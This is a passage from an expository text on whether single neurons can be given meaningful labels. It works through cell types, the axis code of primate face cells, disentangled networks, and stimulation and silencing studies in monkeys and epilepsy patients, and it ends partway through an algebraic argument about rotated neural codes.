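Sorting cells by anatomy can reveal types that tests of the whole population would miss. If one neuron in twenty projects to the striatum and these neurons all have the same profile, they will hardly change the average silhouette score or the typical angle between neighbours. An experimenter who recorded only from those neurons would notice the similarity immediately. But anatomical groups can also differ without being distinct types. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, first found that two layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables, assuming that each neuron encodes one variable. They then repeated the analysis without that assumption and concluded that the layers' organisation does not depend on it.

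Researchers also disagree about which arrangement to expect. Anne Churchland, who worked on the 2014 rat study and helped to produce the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organise because axons do not need precise targets. Posani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which separate populations for separate variables use less energy and fewer connections, but they suggest that the energy saved may be too small to matter compared with what the brain already uses.

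### What an observer gains from types

The result from Yang and colleagues is the most useful for an observer, because if types recur across animals, labels learned in one mouse could apply to the next. In a randomly mixed population, the second mouse's neurons might not match any in the first, and the observer would have to fit a new decoder. Types would also help with unlabelled discovery, since *k*-means can group neurons without information about what they represent. This discovery is only partial, however, because the experimenter chose the variables that make up each profile.

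A type label also leaves out how neurons of that type differ. By the formula above, those differences can account for more than half of a population's possible dimensions, so an observer who knew only the types could miss most of what the population distinguishes. Stefano Fusi, who led the mouse survey with Liam Paninski, similarly told The Transmitter, "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

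Decoding also works on mixed neurons, so it depends less on the existence of types than causal confirmation does. Types help causal confirmation only if they correspond to something an experimenter can target. For example, an experimenter can silence the cells that project to the striatum and leave their neighbours alone. A cluster that exists only in a plot of response profiles cannot be targeted this way, since its members may be scattered among the other cells in the region.

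## How face-selective neurons encode faces

In monkeys, face-selective neurons cluster in face patches, small regions of the temporal cortex in which most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Researchers map the patches with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow, and then lower electrodes into them. *The Third Visual Pathway for Social Perception* (2025) describes at least six patches, arranged from back to front along a groove in the temporal lobe. Humans have similar regions, including the fusiform face area on the underside of the temporal lobe.

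Face-selective cells may be harder to label than they look. In 2009, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone described a patch in which almost every cell was selective for faces. Some cells in AM, a patch near the front of the temporal lobe, responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned, but Chang and Tsao (2017) concluded in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* that these cells are not a monkey version of the Jennifer Aniston cell.

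### Fifty numbers for a face

To find out what the cells respond to, Chang and Tsao needed a way to describe any face with numbers. They built one from 200 photographs of people facing the camera.

1. They marked 58 landmarks on each photograph by hand. The positions of the landmarks give the face's shape.
2. They warped each photograph until its landmarks sat at the average positions. The differences that remain between photographs, such as the darkness of the skin and hair, make up the face's appearance.
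3. They applied principal component analysis to shape and appearance separately, and kept the 25 directions in each along which the faces varied most.

Each face then becomes a list of 50 numbers that describe how it differs from the average face. Most of these numbers have no everyday name. Changing the first shape number, for example, alters the hairline, face width and eye height together. The procedure also works in reverse, so any reasonable list of 50 numbers produces a picture of a realistic face.

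Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces this way and showed two monkeys each face three to five times. They recorded from 205 cells, 99 in AM and 106 in two patches further back. They had chosen cells that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects.

### Projection onto an axis

A face-selective cell's preferred axis is the direction from the average face to a weighted average of all the faces, in which faces that produced more spikes count for more. Each cell's firing rate rose from one extreme of its axis to the other, so its tuning curve was a ramp with no peak in the middle.

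The idea is easier to see with two numbers than with 50. Suppose a face varies only in its width and in how dark its hair is, both measured from the average face, and that two cells follow these rules:

cell 1 = 10 + 4 × width + 2 × darkness

cell 2 = 10 + 2 × width − 4 × darkness

| Face | Width | Darkness | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wide, light hair | 2 | −2 | 14 | 22 |
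| Slightly wide, average hair | 1 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Average width, dark hair | 0 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Wide, dark hair | 2 | 2 | 22 | 6 |

On a graph of darkness against width, the axis of cell 1 is a line through the average face with a slope of 1/2. The projection of a face is the point on that line closest to the face, and the cell's firing rate depends only on where that point is. The three faces in the middle of the table look quite different, but they lie on a line at right angles to the axis, so they have the same projection and cell 1 fires at 14 spikes per second for all of them.

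Cell 2 has a different axis, so it fires at a different rate for each of the three faces. If the two cells fire at rates of 14 and 22, an observer can solve the two equations to get a width of 2 and a darkness of −2. Both cells have linear mixed selectivity, so identifying the exact face requires both rates. When 50 numbers describe a face, it can change in 49 independent directions without changing a given cell's firing rate.

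### Different faces, same response

The main alternative to a projection code was an exemplar code, in which each cell responds most to one particular face and less to others the further they are from it. Such a cell's firing could also ramp up along one axis if its preferred face were extreme, so a ramp alone does not prove that a cell encodes a projection. But an exemplar cell's firing should fall off in every direction from its preferred face, including directions at right angles to the axis, where the firing of a cell that encodes a projection should not change.

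Chang and Tsao measured tuning along 300 directions perpendicular to each AM cell's axis and found it largely flat. To test this more directly, they worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 new faces that varied along the axis and along one perpendicular direction. In 22 cells tested this way, variation along the perpendicular direction affected firing only 8.5% as much as variation along the axis.

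The cells that had seemed to respond to a few individuals behaved the same way, except that they responded only to faces far along their axis. Suppose cell 1 fired only if 4 × width + 2 × darkness reached 12. It would then fire for only the last of the five faces in the table, and an experimenter might name the cell after that person. But it would fire just as strongly for someone with hair of average darkness and a face 3 units wide. This explains why some AM cells respond to several people who look nothing alike.

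The axis model also predicted responses to new faces better than an exemplar model did. For 32 cells, it explained 57% of the variation in firing, against 42% for the exemplar model. Noise would have limited even a perfect model to about 71%. But when Chang and Tsao replaced shape and appearance with a more obvious description, 50 numbers taken from the pixels of the unwarped pictures, the axis model explained only about 30%, so anyone using only that description would have found the same cells much less orderly.

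Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the study, object to the claim that the study "cracked the code" for faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons encode faces, and they call the idea of one cell per face a straw man. They are right about the history, but an exemplar code does not require one cell per face. Many cells could each respond most to one particular face and gradually less to faces that differ more from it. The flat tuning is evidence against this kind of exemplar code too.

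Chang and Tsao suggest that because faces already vary along so many dimensions, the brain doesn't need to encode them with the nonlinear mixing it seems to need in the prefrontal cortex. They simulated a linear decoder that had to pick out one face from 200. With 200 input cells, exemplar cells worked better when the faces varied along only a few dimensions, but axis cells did about as well above six. With only ten input cells, axis cells did better above three dimensions.

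### Reconstructing the face

If firing rates are weighted sums of the 50 numbers, a linear decoder should recover the numbers from the firing rates. For each of the 2,000 faces, Chang and Tsao fitted a decoder on the other 1,999, used it to estimate the face's 50 numbers, and drew a face from those estimates. The drawings looked very much like the faces the monkeys had seen.

Almost any 50 numbers produce a realistic face, so even a decoder with useless inputs would have drawn a convincing portrait, though of the wrong person. A better measure is how often the decoder's numbers were closest to those of the correct face in a group. With all 205 cells and groups of 40 faces, this happened about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. When people saw a reconstruction and had to choose which of two faces it resembled, they chose correctly 88% of the time, and 70% of the time when the wrong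 answer was the most similar of 39 other faces.

Faces can therefore be decoded very well from a population of these cells, even though labels on single cells would mislead. "Face" fairly describes what makes a cell in these patches fire, but changes in its firing rate track a graded direction that may combine a high hairline, wide-set eyes and pale skin, and there is no word for that combination. Chang and Tsao suggest that the face patches measure faces and that the brain identifies people at a later stage. A simple nonlinear step would be enough to combine the responses of a set of axis cells into a response to one person, which could be how concept cells arise. The human feature neurons that Cao, Brunner and colleagues describe would need a similar step.

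### Are the cells' own axes special?

In the two-number example, one cell for width and one for darkness would carry the same information as the two mixed cells, but on rotated axes. If the brain's axes are arbitrary, individual cells can't be given useful labels. But if cells tend to line up with particular directions, an observer might find those directions and learn what each one represents.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for such directions with an artificial network called a β-VAE. The network is trained to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. A penalty, whose strength is β, pushes the numbers to vary independently. The aim, called disentangling, is for each number, or unit, to have one meaning, such as age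 or hairstyle. The network learned from the same 2,100 face photographs that the monkeys had seen, and its training used no labels or brain recordings.

The team then predicted the firing of each of 159 AM neurons from a weighted sum of the network's units, using a method that favours giving weight to only a few units. If one unit gets nearly all the weight, the neuron and the unit are aligned. The β-VAE scored higher on alignment than every alternative the team tested, including the 50 shape and appearance numbers. It scored as high as small groups of the real neurons did when the team compared those groups with the whole population.

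Alignment dropped sharply when the team replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a random mixture of the real neurons' responses, so the match depends on the axes of individual cells as well as on the information in the population. The average cell in the 2017 study looked mixed because it was tuned to about six of the 50 numbers, but a cell that aligns with one β-VAE unit is close to pure. However, the alignment score measures how concentrated the weights are, not how much of a neuron's firing the units explain.

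This is a promising case of unlabelled discovery, because the network found the candidate variables from pictures alone. Naming the variables was harder. The researchers showed 300 people what each of 11 units changed in a face and asked them to choose a label from 17 options. On average, 32% agreed on the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%, so some units had an obvious meaning and others had none that people could agree on. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) found that people could interpret most of the dimensions in a similar model, which also predicted human brain scans well. But scans combine the activity of so many neurons that they can't show whether single human neurons follow those dimensions.

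In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether some axes are privileged, meaning that they recur in separate systems, as arbitrary axes would not. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The most common methods for comparing brains with networks would not detect this consistency, because they use only the distances between responses, which stay the same when the axes are rotated.

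One possible reason for this consistency is that neurons cannot fire at negative rates. Rotating a population's axes can require negative rates, so a real brain cannot use every rotation. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests the related idea that nonlinear steps inside a network make axes privileged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues instead that a hard enough task has so few good solutions that different systems arrive at the same axes. The effect may be weaker in some systems. In language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that individual axes carry information that rotation would destroy, but some rotations align better than the models' own axes.

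If the same axes recur across brains, an observer could reuse their labels, as with cell types that recur from mouse to mouse. Even then, people might not be able to describe the axes their brains share.

### Is the code specific to faces?

Vinken and colleagues argued in 2023 that the code of face cells is not specific to faces. On this view, cells throughout the inferotemporal cortex each project every image onto an axis in one general object space, which researchers usually build from the features that an artificial network uses to classify pictures. Faces lie together in one part of this space, and a face cell is a cell whose axis points toward that part. If this view is right, every object falls somewhere on the same scale, with faces at one end. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* uses the same idea to explain why regions for other categories exist.

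The theory predicts that an axis fitted only on a cell's responses to objects should match one fitted only on its responses to faces. Shi, Bi and colleagues tested this in Tsao's laboratory (*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, 2026). They recorded from two face patches in three monkeys, using up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 objects, and described each picture with 60 numbers from AlexNet, a network trained to classify images.

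Averaged over the whole response, the two axes were unrelated. The cells' object axes mostly pointed towards faces, as the general theory predicts, but their face axes pointed in all directions. When the team fitted the axes separately for each 20 milliseconds, the face axis pointed the same way as the object axis between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed in less than 20 milliseconds, and in 62% of cells in the middle patch it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of object space. Faces that had produced the strongest responses in one of these cells then tended to produce the weakest. The object axis stayed the same throughout.

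Shi and colleagues interpret the early code as used for detecting faces and the later one for telling them apart. Faces reconstructed from the later activity were easier to identify than those from the early activity when the decoder had enough cells, but harder when it had only a few, presumably because the early activity concentrates on the few dimensions along which faces differ most. A decoder fitted on the early activity failed completely on the late activity, and vice versa.

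The mismatch between the averaged axes does not by itself require two codes, because a cell with one fixed but curved response function could have different slopes among faces and among objects. The reversal over time is much harder to explain with a fixed function. A strong response alone does not explain the switch either, since pictures of headless animal bodies drove the cells harder than some faces did, but only the faces triggered it. The front patch switched later than the middle one, so feedback from the front patch is an unlikely cause. The team suspects that connections within each patch cause the switch.

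Both sides therefore seem to be right about part of the response. Vinken and colleagues' theory describes the first 100 milliseconds well, while the later code fits the older view that faces get special treatment. Researchers had also supported that view with the distortions people and monkeys experience when a current stimulates these regions. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their axes probably describe mostly the later code.

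For a single cell, this means that even a correct axis applies to only part of the response. An extra spike at 90 milliseconds and one at 130 milliseconds can indicate opposite kinds of face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that earlier work had examined the axis code only with unfamiliar faces, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that familiarity also changes a cell's axis late in the response. If so, to interpret the cell's firing rate, an observer would need to know whether the monkey had met the person before.

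## Electrical stimulation of face-selective cortex

Electrical stimulation can test whether the rest of the brain uses the information that face-selective neurons carry, which recordings alone cannot show. If the rest of the brain does use it, stimulating these neurons should change how faces look and affect little else.

Experimenters can also silence the neurons to test whether an animal needs the region for a task, whereas stimulation tests whether activity there is enough to change what the animal perceives. The results can differ if, for example, two regions carry the same information. Stimulating either one might then change what the animal sees, but silencing only one might make no difference.

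Face patches suit both methods because neither can pick out single cells. A current affects all the neurons near the electrode tip, and if those neurons respond to unrelated things, it alters many unrelated signals at once. In a face patch, most neighbouring neurons respond to faces.

### Faces hidden in noise

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (2006), Afraz, Kiani and Esteky trained two monkeys to report whether a picture partly hidden by visual noise was a "face" or "non-face" by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds. The non-face pictures included people and animals seen from behind, and the face pictures included masks and sculptures, so the monkeys couldn't succeed by telling living things from objects.

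Before each session, the team measured how well the neurons at a site distinguished faces from other things:

*d′* = (average response to faces − average response to non-faces) / typical spread of the responses

They called a site face-selective if *d′* was above 1. During the task, they passed 50 microamperes through the electrode for 50 milliseconds on randomly chosen trials and fitted the monkey's answers with

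log odds of answering "face" = *a* + *bx* + λ

Here *x* is the visual signal, which runs from −100 for a clear non-face through 0 for pure noise to 100 for a clear face. λ is the effect of the current, and is zero on trials without it. Dividing λ by *b* gives the change in visual signal that would have the same effect. For example, if *b* is 0.05 and λ is 0.5, the current has the same effect as adding 10 points to the visual signal. A monkey that normally calls pure noise a face half the time would do so 62% of the time with the current on.

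The current shifted the monkeys' answers towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and never shifted them towards "non-face". Of the 55 other sites, only one produced a shift, and its *d′* was 0.94, just below the cut-off. More selective sites tended to produce larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The correlation was not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach this part of the cortex. Shifts were larger where the neurons up to half a millimetre away were also face-selective.

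The larger the shift, the more juice the monkeys lost through wrong answers, so they had good reason to ignore the current if they could. But they could answer only "face" or "non-face", so a monkey that chose "face" might have seen a face in the noise or just an odd distortion that seemed closer to a face. The experiment shows that the monkey's brain treated the extra activity as evidence for a face, but it doesn't show what the monkey saw.

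### Two identical faces

A finer test is whether stimulation changes one face into another. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, had monkeys judge whether two pictures were the same. When the team stimulated a face patch, the monkeys almost always called two identical faces different. This happened only when the electrode was near the centre of the patch.

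The current had no effect on judgements of many other objects. This helps rule out the possibility that the monkeys answered "different" whenever they felt something strange, because they would then have made the same mistake with every kind of picture. However, stimulation did affect judgements of some objects that weren't faces, including apples, which are roughly face-shaped, and cartoon houses, which look a little like faces.

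This result partly contradicts the prediction that stimulating face cells should affect only the perception of faces. It fits the view that face cells place every object on a general scale, with faces at one end. It would also make sense if the current added something face-like to whatever the monkey was looking at, and the monkey noticed this more easily on an apple than on an object with a very different shape.

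Silencing face-selective cortex separates faces from other objects more cleanly than stimulating it does. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* describes injections of muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing, into the middle face patch of monkeys that had to find objects in natural scenes. The monkeys became worse at finding faces, but not bodies or other objects, and injections outside the patch did not impair them. The deficit appeared even though the researchers silenced only one of twelve face patches, six in each hemisphere, and the monkeys could move their eyes to bring a face into the half of the visual field that the other hemisphere mainly handles.

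A face patch can influence how an apple looks, even though a monkey doesn't seem to need the patch to find objects. But finding an object is easier than noticing a small change in it, so silencing the patch might still affect a monkey's performance with objects in a harder task.

Face patches matter outside trained tasks too. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024), two monkeys freely viewed each picture for ten seconds. Inactivating the middle face patch with muscimol changed how their eyes moved over faces.

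### Silencing a millimetre of cortex

Muscimol spreads over about three millimetres and works for hours. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, used light to suppress a smaller area. They injected a virus that made neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could suppress the neurons within about a millimetre for a fifth of a second. Two monkeys judged whether a computer-generated face, shown on the left or right of the screen for a tenth of a second, was male or female. The laser came on in half of the trials.

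At face-selective sites, the laser lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the screen, which is the side these neurons mostly respond to. It had no significant effect for faces on the same side, although we would expect one if the laser had merely distracted the monkeys. At sites with little face selectivity, the laser suppressed neurons just as strongly but had no detectable effect on accuracy. In one monkey, the laser also had no effect at face-selective sites before the virus was injected, so heating of the tissue is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

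An effect of 2 points is one extra mistake in fifty trials. The laser typically removed only a third of the spikes evoked by a picture, in a small part of a patch of about three by four millimetres. Muscimol, which silenced more of the patch, produced a gap of 5.5 points between the two sides of the screen. According to Afraz and colleagues, even removing an entire fold of this part of the cortex typically lowers a monkey's performance on object recognition tasks by only about 10 to 15 points. The information therefore seems to be spread widely enough that the monkey can still do the task without any one millimetre of this cortex.

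The experiment also tested whether the brain uses the information a decoder can extract. The team trained a linear decoder to tell male from female faces using the neurons in each of 16 small regions. Silencing tended to impair performance more in regions where the decoder did better, with a correlation of 0.6. This is unusually direct support for the idea that a linear decoder can approximate how the rest of the brain uses information from these neurons.

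Face selectivity predicted the damage almost equally well, with a correlation of 0.57, which allows another explanation. Face-selective neurons might act as a gate, passing anything that looks like a face to a later stage that determines its sex, in which case their own information about sex would be irrelevant. Silencing whole regions could not distinguish the two explanations, because regions that were good at detecting faces also tended to be good at telling male from female faces. At individual recording sites, the two abilities were only weakly correlated (0.25), so silencing cells according to what they respond to might show which explanation is right.

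### Patients looking at real faces

Unlike monkeys, people can describe what they see during stimulation. The human studies, like the concept cell recordings, come from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Doctors often pass current through these electrodes anyway, to map what the tissue does before surgery.

In 2012 Josef Parvizi, a neurologist at Stanford, and his colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in a patient's right fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the fusiform face area. The patient, Blackwell, was looking at Parvizi's face. "Your whole face just sort of metamorphosed," Blackwell told him (Medical Xpress, 2012). Parvizi's features seemed to droop, then returned to normal as soon as the current stopped. Sham stimulation, with no current, had no effect, nor did stimulating nearby sites. Other objects in the room looked the same throughout.

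Two years later, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues reported on ten patients, including Blackwell, in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*. They first identified face-selective electrodes from responses to pictures on a screen. They then delivered currents, mostly of 2 to 8 milliamperes, for one to three seconds while the patient looked at somebody in the room. They mixed in sham trials, with no current, and asked patients to look at objects as well as faces.

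| | Electrodes on the right | Electrodes on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5 | 5 |
| Electrodes in the fusiform gyrus | 26 | 30 |
| Face-selective electrodes | 13 | 12 |
| Patients who reported a change in a face | 5 | 0 |
| Patients who reported only other visual changes | 0 | 4 |

Five patients reported changed faces, and they were the five with electrodes on the right. One of them said of a face, "It was almost like you were a cat." Patients with electrodes on the left saw coloured lights, sparkles and, in one case, birds "like the birds before a Disney movie". If the hemisphere made no difference, the chance that all five reports of changed faces would come from the patients with electrodes on the right is 1 in 252.

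The recordings alone would not have predicted this. Judging by their responses to pictures, the 12 electrodes on the left qualified as face-selective just as the 13 on the right did. Stimulating some electrodes on the right changed how faces looked even though those electrodes were not face-selective. On average, though, the electrodes on the right that had this effect were more selective than those that did not.

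But the left fusiform gyrus may help with naming faces, which the patients weren't asked to do. Rangarajan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stimulating it impaired face naming, and suggest that part of this region has come to be used for language in humans. This could also explain why Afraz, Kiani and Esteky found similar effects on the two sides when they tested one monkey on each side in 2006.

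Jacques Jonas, Bruno Rossion and colleagues have studied face recognition using electrodes implanted in the brain. In 2015 they described a patient who could not recognise faces while they stimulated a face-selective site at the front of the right fusiform gyrus. The patient reported no distortion, so a site can matter for recognising people even if stimulating it doesn't change how their faces look.

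### A face on a box

In all these cases, the patient was already looking at a face. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested whether stimulation could make a patient see a face when none was present. Their patient had electrodes along the fusiform gyrus in both hemispheres. When they stimulated the fusiform face area, he saw an illusory face whatever object he was looking at. Stimulating a nearby site that responded most strongly to colour made him see rainbows instead. He noticed no change in the objects themselves.

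The illusory faces were faint and brief. In a transcript quoted by Discover magazine, the patient looks at a ball and says, "I see an eye, an eye and a mouth, sideways." When he looked at a box, he noticed the eyes and mouth only for about the first second. He also saw an experimenter's face turn into an anime character. Discover notes that his words leave it unclear whether he saw faces on top of the objects or objects that had faces.

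Schalk and colleagues asked whether the brain uses the information about non-face objects that decoders can extract from the fusiform face area. Because the objects themselves did not seem to change during stimulation, the team concluded that the region's only causal role is in perceiving faces. They warned against assuming that the brain uses everything a decoder can find.

The warning is sensible, but the conclusion needs stronger evidence. The patient was describing his impressions, so he could easily have missed a small change in the shape of a box. In Moeller and colleagues' experiment, monkeys compared two pictures, and stimulation changed their judgements of apples. Silencing the region and testing how well subjects can tell similar objects apart would better show whether the brain uses the region's information about objects.

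*Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* reports that patients almost always detected a current in the early visual areas but rarely in the fusiform face area. When they did see something, they described simple shapes and colours, never faces. The current might have been too weak, or the patients might have had nothing suitable to look at, so this result does not show that the region is irrelevant to faces. Still, it makes it less likely that illusory faces are a routine result of stimulating face-selective cortex.

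### From the current to the answer

Experimenters only partly control the events between the stimulation and a monkey's choice or a patient's report. The current reaches far more neurons than the ones they recorded, and a ball of cortex one millimetre across contains tens of thousands. The human experiments used currents 40 to 160 times as strong as the 50 microamperes that shifted the monkeys' choices in 2006, although with much larger electrodes.

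Stanford Medicine (2016) describes a study of four patients that examined how far the effects of a current spread in the primary visual cortex. Researchers can measure this spread because each cell there responds to a known position in the visual field. The fusiform gyrus has no comparable map of faces that they could use to measure how far a current spreads.

Electrical stimulation also excites nerve fibres that pass by the electrode. These fibres may belong to cells in a distant region that nobody recorded, so a change in perception might have little to do with the face-selective neurons at the site. Optogenetic methods reduce this problem because the light affects only cells that produce a light-sensitive protein.

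Second, the activity is unnatural because a current drives many face cells together, whereas a real face makes some fire more and others less. The two cells from the previous section, whose firing rates are 10 + 4 × width + 2 × darkness and 10 + 2 × width − 4 × darkness, illustrate the effect.

For the average face, both cells fire at 10 spikes per second. Suppose a current adds 10 spikes per second to each. A decoder that solves the two equations for rates of 20 and 20 gets a width of 3 and a darkness of −1, which is a much wider face with slightly lighter hair. This distortion combines the two cells' axes, so it doesn't point along either one.

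Patients describe something close to a noticeable but arbitrary distortion. If most of the cells also fire more for faces than for objects, stimulating them together could signal that a face is present, as it seemed to do with the box. An experimenter can therefore predict that stimulation will affect the perception of faces, but not the specific change, such as a sagging nose.

Third, the effects spread to connected regions. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any one of four regions reduced face-selective activity in others, including some in the opposite hemisphere. It's therefore hard to say whether a distorted face comes from the activity added in the stimulated region or the activity lost in others.

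Silencing a face patch raises a similar problem. If it also weakens another patch, an experimenter who sees a monkey make more mistakes can't be sure which patch the monkey needed. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit revealed by fMRI* used brain scans to track how silencing face patches with muscimol injections, singly and in pairs, affected the other patches and the amygdala.

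A patch's preferred category does not always predict the effect of stimulating it. While monkeys categorised pictures, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated a patch that responds mainly to bodies. The effects depended on a mixture of factors, not simply on the patch's preference for bodies.

Finally, patients' reports need interpretation. One of Rangarajan and colleagues' patients noticed nothing when stimulated at 2 milliamperes through one pair of electrodes. At 4, the patient thought the doctor's right eye might have looked different, then added, "maybe that was just me". At 6, a face seemed more masculine and a nose larger. The patient noticed nothing in a sham trial. We would expect this pattern from a real effect, but the patient's descriptions are vague, and the doctor followed up by asking whether particular parts of the body had changed. A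 questioner who knows the current is on can unintentionally influence the answers.

The researchers also have to decide what counts as a change in a face. One patient with electrodes on the left said that one side of a woman's face had become lighter in colour. The reviewers classed this as a visual change unrelated to faces. That is reasonable if a wall would also have looked lighter, but a looser definition of a face change would make the difference between the hemispheres less complete.

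*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes stimulation of 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces at some of the face-selective sites, but never at the other sites or in sham trials. The paper calls these reports anecdotal because limited time and equipment prevented a properly controlled experiment.

Stimulating the brain with weak currents through the scalp needs no surgery, so researchers can recruit more people. *Effects of transcranial electrical stimulation on face identification and related perceptual processes* (2026) reviews 28 studies that used this method. But the currents spread over wide areas, so they can't test whether a particular cluster of face cells contributes to face perception.

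### Drawing what the monkey sees

Arash Afraz, who worked on both the 2006 and 2015 experiments, has since developed a way to get pictures from monkeys of how stimulation changes what they see. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues made neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex respond to light and placed an array of tiny lamps on the cortex's surface. One lamp could activate about a cubic millimetre of cortex.

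The monkeys' only task was to report whether the lamp had come on. In each trial, they looked at a picture for about a second. Midway through, the picture changed for 150 milliseconds, and in half the trials the lamp came on when the picture changed. Since the picture changed in every trial, the monkeys could earn their reward only by detecting the stimulation.

On the day the team introduced the changing pictures, the monkeys' false alarms rose from 8% to 39% in one animal and from 5% to 38% in the other. They were mistaking changes on the screen for stimulation, which suggests that stimulation looked like a change in the picture. They learned to tell the two apart within a day, but some changes still fooled them occasionally, and the team used these mistakes to find the best imitation:

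1. An image-generating network made 400 to 1,000 random variations of a starting picture.
2. The monkeys saw each variation at least five times over several days.
3. A second program selected the variations that caused the most false alarms without making the monkeys miss real stimulation more often.
4. The image network altered the selected pictures slightly to make new ones, and the monkeys went through the next round.

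The team repeated this until some family of similar pictures, shown without stimulation, led the monkeys to report stimulation in more than 60% of trials. This typically took five rounds. The false alarm rate for ordinary random variations stayed at about 3% to 6%. The best picture from the winning family is called a perceptogram. The team repeated the whole procedure at the same site with the same starting picture, weeks later in one monkey and ten days later in the other, and got similar results.

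A perceptogram is only an approximation. The monkeys detected real stimulation more reliably than they mistook the pictures for it, and the search could only find images that the network could generate. The picture on the screen also changed at random during real stimulation, so the monkeys never experienced the lamp's effect alone.

What the monkeys saw depended on where and how strongly the cortex was stimulated and on the picture in front of them. They were worst at detecting the lamp when the screen was blank, which may help explain why some patients see nothing unless they are looking at a face or an object. In the two-cell example, the same current makes every face wider by the same amount, but the real effect is evidently more complicated. A single label for a cluster, such as "face" or "wide face", could not fully describe it.

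The lamp array cannot record neurons, so Shahbazi and colleagues could not compare a perceptogram with the selectivity of the cells that produced it. An experiment that collected perceptograms and also recorded the cells could test an observer's labels much more strictly than the earlier studies did. The observer would predict from the recordings how stimulation would seem to change a picture, then check the prediction against the monkey's mistakes.

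### Labels on single cells

Stimulation and silencing experiments support the label "face" for clusters of neurons in monkeys and for parts of the right fusiform gyrus in humans, but they provide little evidence about individual cells. Neighbouring cells share the label, so it can be tested by stimulating them together, but the current mixes the axes that distinguish one face cell from another. Most of these experiments would have had the same results even if an observer had assigned the wrong axis to every cell in the patch.

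The problem is much worse for concept cells. Suppose that neighbouring cells in the hippocampus respond to unrelated concepts, that each cell responds to 0.5% of the 20,000 concepts a patient knows, and that a current drives a thousand of these cells. About five of them would respond to Jennifer Aniston, and about five to any other concept. The current would favour no concept, so an experimenter who saw no effect could not conclude that the cells are unimportant. It would be just as hard to explain why a patient did think of Aniston.

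None of these face studies activated cells that had been identified as concept cells. The closest comparison is an experiment on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Robinson and colleagues (2020) recorded place cells through a microscope while mice did a memory task in a virtual environment. They worked out which location each cell preferred, then used light to activate only cells whose preferred locations mattered in the task. Activating a small number of these cells biased the mice's behaviour.

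The result supports the labels themselves because the team chose the cells by their labels and left most of their neighbours alone. The same test is easy in an artificial network, where experimenters can set any unit to any value. In a patient, they would have to find several cells for the same person, stimulate them together without their neighbours, and then ask the patient who came to mind. The method used in the mice requires genetically altered neurons and a microscope over the hippocampus, and the wires used to find concept cells in patients cannot stimulate only the chosen cells.

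## Why the same behaviour can rest on different neural codes

An observer cannot work out what an animal's single neurons respond to from behaviour alone. A short piece of algebra shows that two animals can behave identically in every situation even if every neuron in one is easy to label and no neuron in the other is.

### Rotating a code

Suppose a monkey sees spots of light and uses two levers to report each spot's brightness and size, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first monkey, neuron 1 fires in proportion to brightness and neuron 2 in proportion to size, and each lever follows one neuron. In a second monkey, both neurons respond to both variables:

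neuron 1 = 0.71 × brightness + 0.71 × size

neuron 2 = 0.71 × size − 0.71 × brightness

On a graph with one neuron on each axis, the second monkey's responses are the first monkey's turned by 45 degrees. Its levers still work if their connections turn too:

brightness lever = 0.71 × neuron 1 − 0.71 × neuron 2

size lever = 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2

Substituting the firing rates gives brightness for the first lever and size for the second (0.71 is 1/√2, rounded), so both monkeys move the levers exactly the same way for every spot.

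The same holds for any number of neurons. Let *r* be the list of firing rates and *W* the table of readout weights, so that the output is *Wr*. Rotate the activity with any rotation *R*, and give the readout the reverse rotation *R*⁻¹:

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rr*) = *Wr*

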